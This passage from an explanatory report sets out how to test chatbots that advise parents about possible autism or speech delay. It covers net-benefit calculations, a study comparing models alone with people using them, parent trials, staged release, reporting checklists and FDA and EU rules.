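Net benefit depends on what the flag is for. In Philadelphia, 72% of the flagged toddlers had some developmental problem. If a general developmental evaluation would help all those with a problem, the same screen would produce about 42 right flags and 16 wrong ones per 1,000, with a net benefit of about +38 even at a 20% threshold. A tester should therefore calculate net benefit separately for each kind of advice a chatbot gives.

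This calculation can also compare chatbots. Suppose one catches 80% of autistic toddlers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, while a second catches 60% and wrongly flags 4%. If 3% of toddlers are autistic, the first has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5% (19 per 1,000 toddlers, against 16 for the second), but the second is far better at 20% (8, against about 0 for the first). The developer must choose the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick the one that favors its product.

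Net benefit assumes that every missed child loses the same amount and that every wrong flag does the same harm. It also leaves out the effect on other families in the queue unless the tester accounts for that effect when setting the threshold.

### 6. Test with parents

All the steps so far test the chatbot without a parent, so good results may not carry over to real use. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

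| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. The models typically suggested two or more conditions, only about a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking out the correct ones.

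Tests without human participants didn't predict these problems. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, while real people varied much more.

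The study tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own child. But the tested models could already produce most of the correct answers, so a developer can't assume that a better model has solved the problem and has to test with people again.

For developmental flags, the test should randomly assign parents to different wordings of the same judgment. One group might read "speech delay is a common early sign of autism", and another "about 3 in 100 children are autistic, and having few words isn't enough to tell". Researchers would then measure three things:

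- understanding, by asking how many of 100 children like this one have a lasting problem
- anxiety, right after the reply and again some weeks later
- intended action, such as asking for a hearing test, booking a specialist or waiting

If one wording led 50% of parents to ask for a hearing test and another led 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 parents in each group to detect the difference reliably. They should recruit parents with little formal education and parents who speak other languages at home, since volunteers for such studies often have more education than average. Parents also follow through less often than they say they will. In the urban clinics described in the previous section, only about half of the referred families completed the referral, so researchers should check later whether parents called to ask for the test.

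Parents can start by describing invented children to the AI, so that a bad reply doesn't frighten anyone about a real child. They can then describe their own child, with a clinician reading each reply before they see it. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend moving from scenarios toward more realistic conditions.

### 7. Run it silently, then release it in stages

In a silent run, the new version drafts replies to real messages from parents who have agreed to take part, but the parents see only the current version's replies. Reviewers compare the two sets of replies. This can catch problems that the written cases missed, such as the chatbot mishandling a rambling message about sleep that mentions halfway through that the child never points.

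If the families also agree to follow-up, researchers can compare the hidden flags with later assessments, as the Toronto study did with a questionnaire.

The developer can then release the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of families, while a comparison group keeps the old version or gets a standard message with a link to a milestone checklist. For software that teachers see, assigning whole schools to one version or the other makes more sense, because a teacher can't treat one child as flagged and ignore what they have learned from the software about the others.

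Researchers need the comparison group even if the tool proves accurate after release, because a tool can predict well and still harm the people it flags, as van Amsterdam and colleagues proved. They need to compare what happened to the families: how many completed an assessment, how long they and other families waited, how anxious the parents were after three months, and how the children were talking a year or two later.

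Clinics rarely have enough patients for such a trial. We estimated in earlier sections that detecting a small average gain from screening could take about 15,000 children per group. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week, so a large chatbot company could find that many families. Getting their consent and following the children for years would be harder.

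Automatic monitoring is useful but much narrower. OpenAI reports that the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. A monitor that checks for factual errors could easily miss "speech delay is a common early sign of autism", because the sentence is true. The developer should also decide before release what would make it stop flagging possible delays, such as a sharp rise in referrals without a matching rise in children who qualify for help.

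### Reporting the results

Researchers can follow two checklists for what to disclose. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in medicine generally, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both make it easier to see which model researchers tested, what they asked it and how they judged the replies. Neither sets a minimum score, and following them doesn't guarantee a good test.

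In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the CHART checklist and put 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to five chatbots. Raters judged 20 of the 220 replies unsafe. The researchers disclose that they asked each question only once, had no parents help check the questions, and couldn't confirm which version of one chatbot had answered. Readers can tell from this that the results are a snapshot, but following the checklist didn't make the study larger or bring in parents.

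A report on developmental flags should include details that general checklists may not require, such as the definition of a flag, the share of typically developing children in the test, the base rate used to calculate each positive predictive value (PPV), and the number of times each message was run.

### What regulators require

US rules are strictest for products that openly claim to help diagnose autism. The FDA's special controls for these products require the accuracy tests described in the first section, but not a trial showing that the products help children or families.

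The legal status of general chatbots is less certain. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains an exemption from device rules that covers only certain software for health professionals who can check the reasons behind a recommendation. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. That seems to include a chatbot advising a parent about autism. But the legal definition depends on the product's intended use, and chatbot makers say they don't intend their products to replace medical advice. The guidance also isn't binding, and FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

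A maker might instead present its product as a wellness app. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) rules this out for some claims, such as that a computer game "will diagnose or treat autism." A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could help, but only if the notice doesn't name a condition, call the result abnormal or include a clinical threshold.

This rule would prevent an app from telling a parent "this may be autism" on weak evidence. But it also gives makers a reason to prefer vague advice that easily complies, such as "Consider talking to a professional," because a reply that compares the child with a cutoff and explains what the result means might break the rule.

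The FDA also offers less general guidance on testing than before. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Its decision-support guidance, issued three weeks later, still refers to a document with the same title on the website of an international regulators' forum.

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a parent's question about a late talker may not count as high-risk,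 so for now its developer decides whether to run most of the tests described here.
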